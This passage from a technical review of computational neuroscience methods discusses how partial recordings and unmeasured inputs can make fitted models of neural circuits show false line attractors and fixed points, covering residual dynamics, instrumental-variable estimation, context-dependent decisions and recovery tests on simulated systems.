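For long chains V is close to 2√(D/π), where D is the number of neurons, so a chain four times as long appears to have twice the time constant. Recording more of the chain reduces the error. Also recording the middle neuron of the three-neuron chain lowers the longest fitted time constant from 1.875 to 1.24. But recording the last two neurons of a 100-neuron chain gives eigenvalues of about 0.91 and 0.02 and a line attractor score of 3.4.

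Qian and colleagues showed analytically that when the number of recorded neurons stays fixed and the chain grows without limit, the fitted weights approach those of a short chain whose first neuron excites itself with a weight of 1. One eigenvalue tends to 1 and the rest to 0, so the fitted model becomes a perfect line attractor.

Small errors in the weights add to this problem, because the eigenvalues of a chain are extremely sensitive to them. Suppose an estimate of a 25-neuron chain is exact except for a false connection of strength 0.001 from the last neuron to the first. Every eigenvalue then has size 0.001^(1/25), or about 0.76, and the longest time constant is 4.1 instead of 1. In a symmetric network, the same error could not move any eigenvalue by more than 0.001.

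Short chains can also be at risk if their connections are strong. If the connection from a to b has weight w instead of 1, the fitted eigenvalue is w²/(2 + w²). With w = 10 it is 0.98, giving a time constant of 51. In the real circuit, a pulse to a produces a response in b that peaks after one time unit and falls to 9% of its peak after five.

Qian and colleagues found this effect in larger networks with low-rank weights, a popular class of models for cortex. They wrote the weight matrix as MNᵀ, where the columns of N are the r patterns that the network responds to and the columns of M are the r patterns it produces. If the two sets are orthogonal, the output never feeds back, and all the eigenvalues are 0. Yet with strong weights the fitted model has r eigenvalues near 1. In simulations with 300 time units of activity from 5% of 500 neurons, only r − 1 of them came close to 1. A network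 of rank 2 therefore looked like a line attractor and one of rank 3 like a plane attractor, even though the models fit the recorded activity almost perfectly. Latent linear models fitted to the same activity also had a few greatly lengthened time constants.

### Circuits for which a small sample is enough

A fitted model can still show a true line attractor when only a small fraction of the neurons is recorded. Qian and colleagues show that if the weight matrix is normal (its eigenvectors are orthogonal), the real parts of the fitted eigenvalues stay within the range of the true ones, so the fitted model can't have a slower pattern than the circuit. They also show that a symmetric line attractor still gives the fitted model one slow direction if that direction is spread over all the neurons and the attractor is close enough to perfect. Their simulations with 5% of neurons recorded confirmed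 this, and the model fitted to a symmetric network without an attractor did not show one.

Recording only some of the neurons shortens the estimated time constant. In a symmetric network with the same eigenvalues as the line attractor above, one of 0.999 and the rest of 0.2, the regression formula gives a longest time constant of 51 instead of 1,000 when 5% of the neurons are recorded. The estimate shrinks almost in proportion to the recorded fraction. The score falls from 9.6 to 5.4, still far above the threshold. A researcher would correctly report a line attractor but would overestimate its leak about 20-fold.

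The model can also have the wrong number of slow directions. If a symmetric circuit has two slow patterns and one of them involves almost only unrecorded neurons, the model will have one slow direction, so a plane attractor will look like a line attractor. The guarantee for normal circuits rules out false slow patterns but doesn't ensure that the model includes all the real ones.

These results suggest an easy check: refitting the model to random subsets of the recorded neurons. In the symmetric example, discarding half of the neurons cuts the longest time constant from 51 to 26. With a long feedforward chain, Qian and colleagues found that the score is high when the recorded fraction is small. A time constant that stays the same or lengthens as neurons are removed is therefore a reason to suspect a chain. The check relies on the theory of linear, noise-driven circuits, so researchers should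 test it on simulated circuits of both kinds before relying on it.

*Exploring the suitability of piecewise-linear dynamical system models for cognitive neural dynamics* estimates how many neurons are enough, using simulated data from a model of perceptual decisions. Fits to spike counts were good when there were at least ten neurons per latent variable and the neurons fired, on average, not much less than 0.5 spikes per bin. This guideline is useful when the dynamics really have few dimensions. But a researcher who assumed five latent variables for the 500-neuron chain would wrongly conclude that 50 neurons were enough. That circuit has 500 dimensions, so no recording could supply ten neurons for each.

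A small sample of neurons can lead to inaccurate reconstructions even when the latent dynamics are simple. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) considers an ideal case in which the researcher already knows the weights that connect each recorded neuron to the latent variables. Even then, dynamics reconstructed from a very sparse sample can differ greatly from the true ones, and they vary from one sample to the next.

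Qian and colleagues also did not try to recover individual connections. They consider it extremely challenging to infer synaptic weights exactly from activity, even if every relevant neuron is recorded, citing *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (Das and Fiete, 2020). In a strongly recurrent network, the activity of many neurons rises and falls together, so recordings give a regression little information about which neurons drive the others. The hope was that fixed points and time constants would be easier to recover than weights, which is partly true for normal circuits.

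### False cycles and fixed points in nonlinear models

In a linear model, the fitted eigenvalues stayed below 1 because activity would otherwise grow without limit. Nonlinear models don't have this constraint. Qian and colleagues repeated the comparison with tanh networks. As in the one-unit tanh network in the last section, the origin becomes unstable if the fitted weights have an eigenvalue with a real part above 1. Activity must then settle into something else, such as another fixed point, a repeating cycle or chaos.

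Qian and colleagues' main example was a non-normal network of 500 neurons and rank 2, whose nonzero eigenvalues were 0.5 ± 0.5i. Disturbances near its origin eventually die out. They recorded 10% of the neurons and fitted a tanh network by regression. The fitted weights had a pair of complex eigenvalues with real parts above 1, and the fitted model had a limit cycle that the original network lacked.

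They then tried three other common methods:

- CORNN, which turns the fit into a convex optimization problem. It requires a slightly different network equation, so they changed the circuit to match.
- Backpropagation through time, which adjusts the weights by following prediction errors back through a sequence of steps.
- FORCE, which corrects the weights repeatedly while the network runs.

Every method gave the wrong attractor structure, and many overestimated the eigenvalues and produced false cycles. In separate examples with rank-3 networks, models fitted to 5% of the neurons had false stable fixed points or missed real ones. Different fitting methods can share these errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence for an attractor.

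Qian and colleagues describe their simulations as proofs of concept, not as estimates of how often the problem occurs. They chose strongly non-normal circuits, and the simulations don't show how many real circuits are like that.

### Hidden units and time delays

One possible remedy is to add units to the model that stand for the missing neurons. In the two-neuron chain, one hidden unit would make an exact model possible. Qian and colleagues tested this on a non-normal network without low-rank structure. They recorded 10% of its neurons and trained the model by backpropagation through time. The model still overestimated the eigenvalues when they added 200 hidden units.

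The two-neuron chain suggests why the data give so little guidance. The correlation between b's activity at one time and its activity a time s later is e^(−s)(1 + s/3) in the circuit and e^(−2s/3) in the one-unit model. At s = 1 these are 0.49 and 0.51. A hidden unit that reproduced the chain would improve the fit only slightly, and training may first find a simpler solution with a large eigenvalue. Agreement between models with extra parts should not be taken as success either. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, adding current branches made the fitted descriptions of a neuron's hidden state vary less from fit to fit, but this did not establish that the models had recovered its dynamics.

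Another remedy uses the past activity of the recorded neurons to stand in for the missing ones. Rupe, Vesselinov and Crutchfield (2022), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems*, explain how models built on these past values, called delay coordinates, account implicitly for unobserved variables. Without noise, this is easy for the two-neuron chain, because the unseen activity of a equals db/dt + b, which two successive measurements of b approximate. A chain of D neurons would need D − 1 successive derivatives. With time steps of 0.01, each derivative magnifies independent measurement noise about 140-fold, so the method soon becomes impossible as D grows.

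Comparing delays can still reveal a false time constant, because a single decaying variable has the same time constant at every delay. In the two-neuron chain with a weight of 10, predicting b from its own value an instant earlier gives a time constant of 51. Predicting it over one time unit gives 3.2, and over five units 1.6, so the slow decay is an artifact. The check is much weaker for a long chain. For the last neuron of a 100-neuron chain, the estimate falls only from 11.3 to about 9.6 when the delay grows to ten units, which a researcher could easily miss in noisy data. *Identification of recurrent dynamics in distributed neural populations* similarly reports that a method for fitting linear models in successive time windows recovers attractors better with a longer prediction horizon.

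Qian and colleagues also applied delays to their two integrator circuits. They combined up to 20 delayed copies of the recorded activity and plotted the two leading principal components, which did not appear to distinguish the line attractor from the chain. The test was limited, since the longest span of delays was about four time units in a simulation of 50, and they leave a fuller investigation to future work. They also note that delay methods mostly aim to recover the dimension and shape of the dynamics and are poorly suited to finding which variables drive which.

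### Low-rank models with more dimensions

If the problem comes from having too few latent variables, adding more may help. Low-rank networks are a natural candidate because they can have one unit for every recorded neuron while limiting the number of dynamical dimensions. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022) proposed them for this purpose in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*. But low rank alone does not protect against missing neurons, since several of the false attractors above came from low-rank circuits.

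Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025) give the most direct reply to Qian and colleagues in *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*. They pooled 7,884 neurons from the anterior lateral motor cortex of 28 mice. In each trial, a tone indicated whether the mouse should lick left or right, and the mouse had to wait 1.2 seconds before responding. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues fitted a separate low-rank network to each hemisphere, using the average activity on correct left and right trials.

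Each network had three dimensions aligned with the stimulus, the choice and the response. Increasing the number of dimensions from three to 12 greatly improved the match with the task-related directions in the data, and the error on held-out data was lowest with 10 to 12. Explained variance rose only from 90% to 97%, so many researchers following the usual rule would have stopped adding dimensions early. In the fitted networks, activity grew strongly for a time and then settled into one of two attractors, one for each choice.

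Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues measured the non-normality of the fitted interactions with the Henrici index, which is 0 for a normal matrix and 1 for a matrix whose eigenvalues are all 0, such as a pure chain. The average index was 0.78. Partial observation can make a non-normal circuit look like a line attractor, but the fitted dynamics remained strongly non-normal. They take this to suggest that their model has about as many dimensions as the cortical activity.

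This is reassuring about the number of dimensions but less informative about the attractors, because a model with a false attractor can also have a high index. In the limit that Qian and colleagues derived, the fitted model is a chain whose first neuron excites itself. With ten neurons, its index is √(9/10), or about 0.95, even though its line attractor is entirely false. A high index shows only that the fit has kept some feedforward structure.

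Better evidence comes from trials in which the signal to respond arrived late, after 1.8 seconds. The recorded activity along the choice dimension had stabilized by 1.2 seconds, as the model predicted. With the model's 40 ms time constant for neurons, a chain of patterns would need about 15 more patterns to cover the remaining 0.6 seconds. Such a chain is possible, but two attractors are a simpler explanation, and this evidence comes from the recordings as well as the fit. The model also often had two attractors when fitted to single trials from a session with 102 simultaneously recorded neurons.

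Even if the attractors are real, they may not belong to the cortex alone. In experiments, silencing the motor thalamus, a deeper structure connected to this cortical area in both directions, almost completely abolished the cortical activity. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues therefore also fitted a model that included 1,932 thalamic neurons, and cutting the connections in either direction greatly reduced its activity. A model fitted only to cortical neurons must represent the loop through the thalamus as connections within the cortex. It may have the right fixed points, because thalamic activity is also constant when the loop is at a fixed point, but they are fixed points of the cortex and thalamus together.

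The time constants at those points can be wrong. Suppose one cortical and one thalamic neuron excite each other with a weight of 0.99 and have no other connections. The loop has a time constant of 100, but if we record only the cortical neuron and apply the regression formula, we get a self-connection of 0.99², or about 0.98, and a time constant of 50. Inputs from areas that receive nothing back are another problem, because they can hold activity in place without any loop.

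### Constraints from known wiring

Anatomy can rule out some of the false connections. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tests this in a simulated zebrafish brain, where the true interactions are known. One population of neurons drives another, but the best model found without anatomical constraints largely failed to capture this. It relied on false recurrent connections within the driven population, just as the regression in the two-neuron chain gave b a connection to itself. When the researchers started the models in a saturated state and let them relax, this model also decayed at the wrong rates and oscillated, which the true system did not.

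Another model received a mask that specified which neurons in the driving population connect to which neurons in the driven one, but not how strongly. It recovered the signs and relative strengths of the interactions, and its relaxation closely followed that of the true system. This is encouraging because a wiring diagram can provide such a mask without measuring synaptic strength. However, the test used a simulation, and a real wiring diagram may be incomplete or come from a different animal.

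A mask that excludes only some of the absent connections may move the error to the others. Suppose we record the last two neurons of the 100-neuron chain and know only that neurons don't connect to themselves. The mask prevents false self-connections, but the regression gives the last neuron a false connection of 0.83 back to the one before it. Together with the true forward connection of 1, this forms a loop with eigenvalues of 0.91 and −0.91. The longest time constant is 11.1, about the same as without the mask, and the line attractor score rises from 3.4 to 4.4. Only a mask that also excludes the backward connection restores the correct eigenvalues of 0.

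Qian and colleagues expect the decisive evidence to come from disturbing the activity directly, but they leave open how precisely an experimenter would have to target the stimulation to tell a line attractor from a feedforward chain. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* describes using direct disturbance to test the line attractor that Nair and colleagues inferred.

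## Separating internal dynamics from unmeasured inputs

Suppose activity in prefrontal cortex holds steady while a monkey waits to respond. Prefrontal cortex may have an attractor at that level of activity, or another area may be sending it a constant signal. The review *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) lists this ambiguity among the field's open problems, because purely observational methods do not easily separate causal influence from an unobserved "common drive".

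In *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation*, Galgali, Sahani and Mante say that inferring recurrent dynamics (the changes that the recorded circuit produces by itself) is generally ill-posed when the inputs are unknown. They remove part of the difficulty by studying how single trials deviate from the average.

### Circuits that share an average trajectory

Researchers often average the activity over all trials of a condition and fit their model to the averages. Call the average trajectory x̄(t), and suppose that the circuit follows dx/dt = f(x) + u(t), where f is the internal rule and u is the unmeasured input. Now take any other smooth rule g and give it the input

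v(t) = dx̄/dt − g(x̄(t)).

Noise aside, two circuits with different internal rules can have exactly the same average trajectory if their inputs make up for the difference. We therefore can't infer anything about the internal rule from the average trajectory without assuming something about the input, for example that it is constant, weak or the same in several conditions.

Suppose that the average activity rises from 0 towards 1 as 1 − e^(−t). Three very different circuits can produce it:

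| Internal rule | Input | Kind of circuit | A deviation of 0.1, one time unit later |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = −x + u | 1 | Point attractor | 0.037 |
| dx/dt = u | e^(−t) | Line attractor | 0.1 |
| dx/dt = x + u | 2e^(−t) − 1 | Unstable point | 0.27 |

Once the input has settled, the state x = 1 is a fixed point of all three circuits, but only the point attractor pulls nearby states towards it. We can't identify the circuit from the average activity, because the average follows a single path and doesn't show what happens to states near it. Single trials deviate from that path, and the last column shows that their deviations behave differently in each circuit.

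### How an unknown input changes the fixed points

A constant input can move or remove fixed points. With an input u, the earlier example becomes dx/dt = x − x³ + u. At u = 0.2, its fixed points move from −1, 0 and 1 to about −0.88, −0.21 and 1.09. As u increases past about 0.38, the lower attractor and the unstable point meet and disappear. At u = 0.5, the only fixed point is an attractor at about 1.19. A researcher who records the circuit only at u = 0.5 could correctly find one attractor but conclude, wrongly, that the circuit can't store two memories.

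Line attractors are more fragile, since dx/dt = u has no fixed points under any nonzero constant input. An approximate line attractor keeps a fixed point, but a weak input can move it a long way. For example, an input of 0.05 moves the fixed point of dx/dt = −0.01x + u from 0 to 5.

An unmeasured input can also give the fitted model fixed points that the circuit lacks. Suppose a circuit follows dx/dt = −x + u, with u = 1 before every reach to the right and u = −1 before every reach to the left. Its activity settles at 1 or −1, although it never has more than one fixed point at a time. A model without inputs must produce both end states with a single equation. The equation dx/dt = (x − x³)/2 does this with attractors at 1 and −1 and an unstable fixed point at 0. The eigenvalues at the attractors equal the circuit's, −1, but the effect of a small perturbation near 0 grows in the model and shrinks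 in the circuit.

Something similar happens with real recordings. LFADS, a widely used method, fits a recurrent network to single trials. When researchers fitted the standard version to macaque motor cortex activity during reaching, the network had several fixed points at once, and the starting state of each trial determined which of them mattered. When they added a constant input, inferred separately for each trial, the network had a single fixed point that depended on the context. Both versions decoded the monkeys' movements about equally well, so decoding performance is no reason to prefer either count.

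### Residual dynamics, step by step

Suppose that the activity moves in time bins according to

x′ = F(x) + u + noise,

where x′ is the state in the next bin and u is the same on every trial of a condition. Let δ be the deviation of one trial from the condition's average. If we subtract the average, the input cancels and leaves approximately

δ′ = Aδ + noise.

Here A is the Jacobian of the internal rule F at the average state, so it can change during a trial as the average moves. Galgali and colleagues call the evolution of these deviations the residual dynamics. In effect, they treat the random differences between trials as small disturbances that the experimenter did not have to deliver. They applied the idea to prefrontal recordings from two monkeys that watched a field of moving dots and reported its direction with a saccade, a rapid eye movement. The analysis has five steps:

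1. They align the recording sessions, 164 from one monkey and 80 from the other. Different sessions sample different neurons, so they find 20 patterns of activity in each session whose average time courses match those in other sessions with similar target positions. They can then pool trials, which gave them 15,524 trials from 41 sessions for one set of target positions.
2. They subtract from each trial the average for its choice and time, which leaves the deviations, or residuals.
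3. They find the directions in which a deviation at one time predicts deviations at later times, called the dynamics subspace. Independent noise in the spike counts does not carry over from one bin to the next, so these directions mostly exclude it. Cross-validation selected eight directions for both monkeys.
4. They predict each deviation from the three preceding bins and use the prediction in place of the noisy measurement.
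5. They regress the next deviation on this prediction to estimate A, with a separate matrix for each time and choice and a penalty on abrupt changes over time.

Pooling the sessions matters because the method needs many trials. One monkey's largest session had 875 trials for one choice, and analysing it alone gave only four dimensions. The main properties of the estimated dynamics were similar to those from the pooled sessions, but the faster-decaying patterns were hard to estimate from so few trials.

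### Why ordinary regression gives eigenvalues that are too small

Steps 4 and 5 together make up two-stage least squares, a method that economists use when ordinary regression would be biased. To see why it is needed, take a single deviation x that shrinks by a factor λ in every bin. Let its variance be P, and let the measurement y equal x plus independent noise of variance N. Regressing the next measurement on the present one gives a slope of

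λP / (P + N),

because the noise adds to the variance of y but not to the covariance between successive measurements. With λ = 0.9 and as much noise as signal, the estimate is 0.45. The time constant then appears to be about 1.3 bins when it is 9.5.

Using the measurement one bin earlier avoids this problem. Its covariance with the next measurement is λ²P, and its covariance with the present one is λP. The first divided by the second is λ, whatever the amount of noise. Statisticians call the earlier measurement an instrument. The textbook section *34.3 Estimation* explains that an instrument must be correlated with the variable it predicts and uncorrelated with the error in the equation of interest. The earlier measurement meets both conditions if the inputs that vary from trial to trial are independent from one bin to the next.

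Instrumental variables can also greatly reduce bias in nonlinear models. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Instrumental variables system identification with $L^p$ consistency*, tested an instrumental-variable estimator on a Lorenz system driven by an external force. Compared with least squares, it reduced the bias in the parameter estimates 200-fold in continuous time and 500-fold in discrete time. The method assumes only that the unknown parameters enter the model linearly, as they do in SINDy.

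Galgali and colleagues checked their procedure on simulated activity with three latent variables and 20 observed ones. Midway through each trial, they switched the dynamics from slow to fast decay, from normal to non-normal, or from one degree of rotation to another. The procedure estimated the dynamics accurately before and after the switch, with both Gaussian and Poisson noise, whereas ordinary least squares consistently underestimated the eigenvalues.

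The procedure works less well when the true deviations are small. In another simulation, longer time bins removed the bias in the estimates when the trials varied a lot, but the estimates were biased at every bin size when the trials varied too little. For the monkeys, the estimates had leveled off by a bin length of 45 ms, the length Galgali and colleagues used.

### Telling a saddle from a line attractor

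Galgali and colleagues also simulated three models of a decision, one with a saddle point, one with a line attractor and one with a point attractor, and gave each its own inputs. They compared the models' effective dynamics, which combine the recurrent dynamics with the input, and then their residual dynamics. For both comparisons they used the average cosine similarity between the flow fields, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way everywhere and 0 when they are at right angles on average.

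| Models compared | Effective dynamics | Residual dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Saddle and line attractor | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Saddle and point attractor | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Line attractor and point attractor | 0.95 | 0.58 |

Fitting a flow field to the average activity without modeling the input would give almost the same flow in all three cases. The residual dynamics distinguish the saddle from the point attractor very well. They distinguish the two attractors less well, because both pull deviations back in most directions and differ mainly in how slowly deviations decay along one direction. Residual dynamics improve most on effective dynamics when the input is strong.

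### What the monkeys' residuals showed

In the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, the residual dynamics changed during the trial but were consistently stable, so deviations from the average shrank. This is evidence against models in which prefrontal cortex makes the decision by itself, through a saddle point that pushes activity towards one choice or the other. It doesn't rule out an instability in another area that sends its output to prefrontal cortex.

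Prefrontal trajectories rotate strongly around the time of a saccade, and Galgali and colleagues conclude that inputs from upstream areas drive this rotation. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) had described a similar sequence in a context-dependent decision task, with linear accumulation followed by rotation. Activity spiraling around a fixed point with complex eigenvalues could also produce the rotation, but then the single-trial deviations should spiral too. A model fitted to the average trajectories without inputs would probably have contained such a fixed point.

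Around the saccade, the eigenvalues of the residual dynamics also shrank, so deviations decayed faster, and the neurons' firing varied less from trial to trial. Variability fell in the same way when the stimulus appeared, but the eigenvalues did not shrink then. A drop in variability is therefore weak evidence that a stronger attractor now controls the activity.

### What residual dynamics can't determine

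Residual dynamics do not give the positions of the circuit's fixed points. A deviation of zero stays at zero by construction, so the fixed point of the residual dynamics always lies on the average trajectory, wherever the circuit's own fixed points are. As Galgali and colleagues point out, we can find the fixed points of the recurrent dynamics only if we know the inputs, which most experimenters do not. Subtracting the average also removes any drift that is the same on every trial, even if the circuit produces it. In Galgali and colleagues' simulated model of movement, activity drifted along a channel, and the drift did not appear in the residuals.

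Researchers can still use the method to test a fitted model's fixed points. They compute the model's Jacobian at states along the average trajectory and compare its eigenvalues with those of the residual dynamics at the same times and for the same bin length. A model with a saddle near the start of the trial should predict that deviations grow there. If the recorded deviations shrink instead, the saddle probably belongs only to the model.

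### Inputs that make the circuit look slow

The cancellation of the input depends on its being the same on every trial. Real inputs vary, and if the variation lasts longer than one bin, it distorts the estimate. Suppose that the deviation x in the recorded area and the deviation e in its input follow

x′ = 0.5x + e
e′ = 0.8e + noise.

In the recorded area, half of any deviation decays in each bin. With the variance of e set to 1, the steady-state covariance C of x and e satisfies C = 0.4C + 0.8, so C = 4/3. The variance P of x satisfies P = 0.25P + C + 1, so P = 28/9. A regression of x′ on x would therefore give a slope of 0.5 + C/P, or about 0.93.

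In general, an internal eigenvalue a and an input autocorrelation b give an estimate of

(a + b) / (1 + ab),

which here is 1.3/1.4. The recorded area has a time constant of 1.4 bins and appears to have one of 13.5. With 45 ms bins, that is about 610 ms instead of 65 ms, which is long enough for someone to report that the area accumulates evidence. The estimate is also three times the input's own time constant of 4.5 bins. As in the two-neuron chain, the error arises because present activity helps to predict the coming input.

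Two-stage least squares does not remove this error. Earlier activity reflects earlier input, which is correlated with the present input, so earlier activity is no longer a valid instrument. In this example, using the preceding bin as the instrument gives an estimate of 0.87 and a time constant still about five times too long.

The formula also stays the same if we exchange a and b, so a fast area with a slow input is indistinguishable from a slow area with a fast input. Regressing x′ on the present and previous bins would recover the two eigenvalues, 0.5 and 0.8, but would not show which one belongs to the recorded area. Galgali and colleagues found the same equivalence in two-dimensional simulations. When only the upstream area had rotational dynamics, the recorded area's residual dynamics were rotational too, and exchanging the two areas' dynamics did not change them.

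If the prefrontal rotations come from input, that input is probably much the same from trial to trial. If an upstream area generated the rotation by its own recurrent dynamics, and noise in that area reached prefrontal cortex, the prefrontal deviations should have rotated too, but they did not.

A sudden change in the input can make a stable circuit look unstable. Suppose the input in the example is independent from bin to bin and then suddenly acquires its autocorrelation of 0.8. One bin later the estimated eigenvalue is 1.10, and it stays above 1 for three bins before falling towards 0.93. In Galgali and colleagues' simulations, an instability also appeared briefly after a correlated input began, but a change in the variance of an uncorrelated input caused no error. A short burst of apparent instability at the start of a stimulus is therefore a reason to suspect the input before the circuit.

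Positive correlations in the input make the estimated eigenvalues too large, so the finding that prefrontal dynamics are stable is fairly safe. A finding that an area has a line attractor would not be, since correlated input could produce an estimated eigenvalue of 0.93 or more. Recording the upstream area in the same trials would help a great deal, because the regression could then include the input. In the example, regressing x′ on both x and e gives the correct coefficient of 0.5.

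### Models that infer their inputs

Another approach is to estimate the input together with the dynamics. Some versions of LFADS do this with an additional network that infers an input for each time bin from the recorded activity and feeds it to the recurrent network. An unrestricted input could account for all of the activity without any contribution from the recurrent dynamics, so training includes a penalty on large or complicated inputs.

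How the model divides the activity between input and dynamics then depends on the penalty. Suppose the activity again rises as 1 − e^(−t), and the true circuit is the point attractor with a constant input of 1. Over five time units, the total squared input is 5 for this circuit, 3.0 for the unstable point and 0.5 for the line attractor. The linear rule with the smallest total is dx/dt = 0.14x + u, which is slightly unstable. A penalty on squared input would therefore select a model in which deviations grow, although in the true circuit they decay with a time constant of 1.

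If the model's internal rule includes an adjustable constant that the penalty ignores, the model can use dx/dt = −x + 1 with no input. This is correct if the true circuit is the point attractor. But if the true circuit is the line attractor with the input e^(−t), the fitted model will still have a point attractor. No setting of the penalty is right for both circuits, because both produce the same average.

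Single trials constrain such a model better than trial averages do, because they also contain deviations from the average. But an input that varies from trial to trial and persists over time can look like slow dynamics, and the penalty again determines how much of the slowness the model assigns to the circuit. Researchers should therefore refit the model with weaker and stronger penalties and with a constant input for each trial, and report only the fixed points that appear in every fit. They should also compare the inferred input with task events. An input that rises shortly after a stimulus is plausible, but one that opposes the model's own dynamics throughout a delay with no task events may be compensating for errors in those dynamics.

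### Changed inputs or changed dynamics

The ambiguity affects the well-known question of how prefrontal cortex ignores irrelevant information. Monkeys saw moving colored dots and had to judge the direction of motion or the dominant color, depending on the context. In recurrent networks trained on this task, the inputs stayed the same while the recurrent dynamics changed with the context. Recordings from the monkeys seemed consistent with this mechanism, because evidence they had to ignore still appeared in the prefrontal activity.

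*Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* tests this explanation by fitting linear models directly to the activity during the 750 ms when the monkeys saw the dots. One class of models allowed the dynamics matrix to differ between contexts but kept the inputs the same. Another kept the matrix fixed but allowed the directions and strengths with which motion and color entered the latent state to differ. The fitting procedure inferred the inputs from the data and penalized strong ones.

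Both classes predicted held-out conditions about equally well. A model that allowed both kinds of change did no better, and a model that could change only its starting state did substantially worse. A much more flexible model that could also capture nonlinear dynamics had little or no advantage, so poor linear fits did not cause the ties. In the models with changed dynamics, the circuit briefly amplified the relevant input. In the models with changed inputs, the irrelevant inputs were only modestly weaker than the relevant ones, by 38% on average for motion and 22% for color after the first 200 ms.

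This experiment constrained the models more than a single average trajectory would. The models had to use the same motion and color inputs across many combinations of stimuli, which is why they could predict a combination that the fit had left out. These constraints excluded models in which only the starting state changed with context, but they could not determine whether context changed the inputs or the dynamics. A finding that a circuit's eigenvalues change with context therefore depends on the assumption that its inputs stay the same.

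Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, explain how a small change of input can have such a large effect. They assume that the circuit accumulates evidence on a line attractor. A brief pulse of evidence moves the state by a vector i. After the state relaxes back to the line, its position has changed by the dot product s · i, where s is the selection vector, which the recurrent dynamics determine. Let Δ stand for the difference between the contexts in which a feature is relevant and irrelevant, and a bar for the average over the two. Then

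Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī.

The first term on the right measures the effect of a change in the input, and the second measures the effect of a change in the circuit's dynamics.

Suppose s = (1, 1, 0) and the line attractor lies along the first axis. A pulse of evidence is (0, 0.5, 1) in the relevant context and (0, 0, 1) in the irrelevant context. The pulse is only 11% shorter in the irrelevant context, and its third component, which we could easily decode from the neurons, is the same in both. Yet the pulse's effect on the decision falls from 0.5 to 0. So even if we can decode the evidence from prefrontal activity in both contexts, the inputs may still differ between them.

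To measure how single clicks affect neural activity, Pagan and colleagues trained rats to judge either the location or the pitch of a random 1.3-second sequence of clicks. They recorded 3,495 neurons from two frontal areas of seven rats. They distinguish changes in the input that are parallel to the line attractor from changes at right angles to it. A parallel change affects the position on the line immediately, while a change at right angles affects it only gradually, as the state relaxes. A change in the recurrent dynamics also has a gradual effect. The timing of the response can therefore reveal a parallel change in the input, but it can't by itself distinguish a change at right angles from a change in the recurrent dynamics.

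For example, suppose y follows dy/dt = −y and the decision variable x follows dx/dt = ky. In the relevant context, k = 1 and a pulse raises y by 1, so x rises as 1 − e^(−t). In the irrelevant context, x stays at zero at every moment whether the circuit changes k to 0 or k is still 1 and the pulse never reaches y.

All the rats performed well, but their behavior and neural activity varied a lot from animal to animal. Pagan and colleagues found that existing recordings and models are compatible with every combination of the three mechanisms. Standard training methods, however, produced recurrent networks in only a small part of this range. Finding that a network trained on the task uses a changed selection vector is therefore poor evidence that an animal does.

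The theory also assumes the line attractor. In the rats, choice-related activity moved along an almost straight line while the clicks played, as the theory predicts. But an input that pushes the activity in a constant direction can also make the average path straight, so the straight path is weaker evidence for the attractor than it may seem.

Residual dynamics, meaning how deviations from the average activity evolve, could help separate changes in recurrent dynamics from changes in inputs. If the context changes the recurrent dynamics, it should also change the residual dynamics, whereas if it changes only the inputs, it should not, at least in a nearly linear circuit. The monkey recordings behind the linear models can't be used for this test, because the experimenters did not record the neurons simultaneously and the models were fitted to averages. A data set with many simultaneously recorded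 neurons could be used, provided that the correlations in the input do not change with context. Otherwise the experimenter has to control the activity directly, as in the interventions that Tolle and colleagues simulated.

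## Trying the whole procedure on simulated systems with known fixed points

Each check so far detects one kind of error, but a recovery test checks the entire analysis at once. A researcher simulates a system whose fixed points are known from its equations, records from it under the conditions of the real experiment, and sees whether the analysis finds those fixed points. If the analysis fails on a simulated system that resembles the real one, there is little reason to trust its result for the real one.

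### Running a recovery test

Suppose an experiment recorded 60 neurons over 200 trials, and the fitted model has two latent variables, two attractors and a saddle. The simulated system should have fixed points of the same kinds. The researcher should record 60 of its neurons for 200 trials of the same length, and these neurons should match the real ones in firing rate and trial-to-trial variability. If the real neurons belong to a much larger circuit, the simulated ones should too. Simulated data that are more informative than the real recording can hide failures. For example, the neurons simulated in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* fired far more spikes per time bin than most real neurons do, which made that test easier.

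The researcher then repeats every step of the real analysis on the simulated spikes, including those that usually depend on judgment, such as choosing the latent dimension, the regularization strength and the speed below which a point counts as fixed. They must make these choices without using the known answer. For example, choosing two latent variables because the simulated system has two would leave untested a step where the real analysis could go wrong.

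It's best to count missing and spurious fixed points separately, because a fitted model that lacks one true point and has one spurious one still has the right total. For each matched pair of fitted and true points, the researcher compares the number of growing directions and then the time constants rather than the eigenvalues, since two eigenvalues close to 1 can be nearly equal and still have very different time constants.

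Comparing the positions of fixed points takes more care, because the model's coordinates are arbitrary. The researcher can fit an affine map from the true latent space to the model's and measure how close each true fixed point lands to its counterpart. The map has to be fitted to the activity along the trajectories, not to the fixed points themselves. In a plane, an affine map can take any three points that don't lie on a line to any other three, so a map fitted to two attractors and a saddle would usually align them perfectly, however wrong the model was. Comparing the firing rates at each fixed point avoids this problem, since firing rates need no alignment.

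One simulated recording is not enough, because the result depends on the noise in that recording. With 100 recordings, each with new noise, the researcher can estimate how often the analysis finds an attractor that exists.

### Simulating a rival

A high recovery rate doesn't measure how often the analysis reports an attractor that does not exist, so the researcher also needs to simulate a system that produces similar activity without the claimed fixed points. If the claim is a line attractor, this system could be the feedforward chain that Qian and colleagues used. If the claim is a pair of attractors, it could be a circuit that has a single attractor and receives a different input before each choice.

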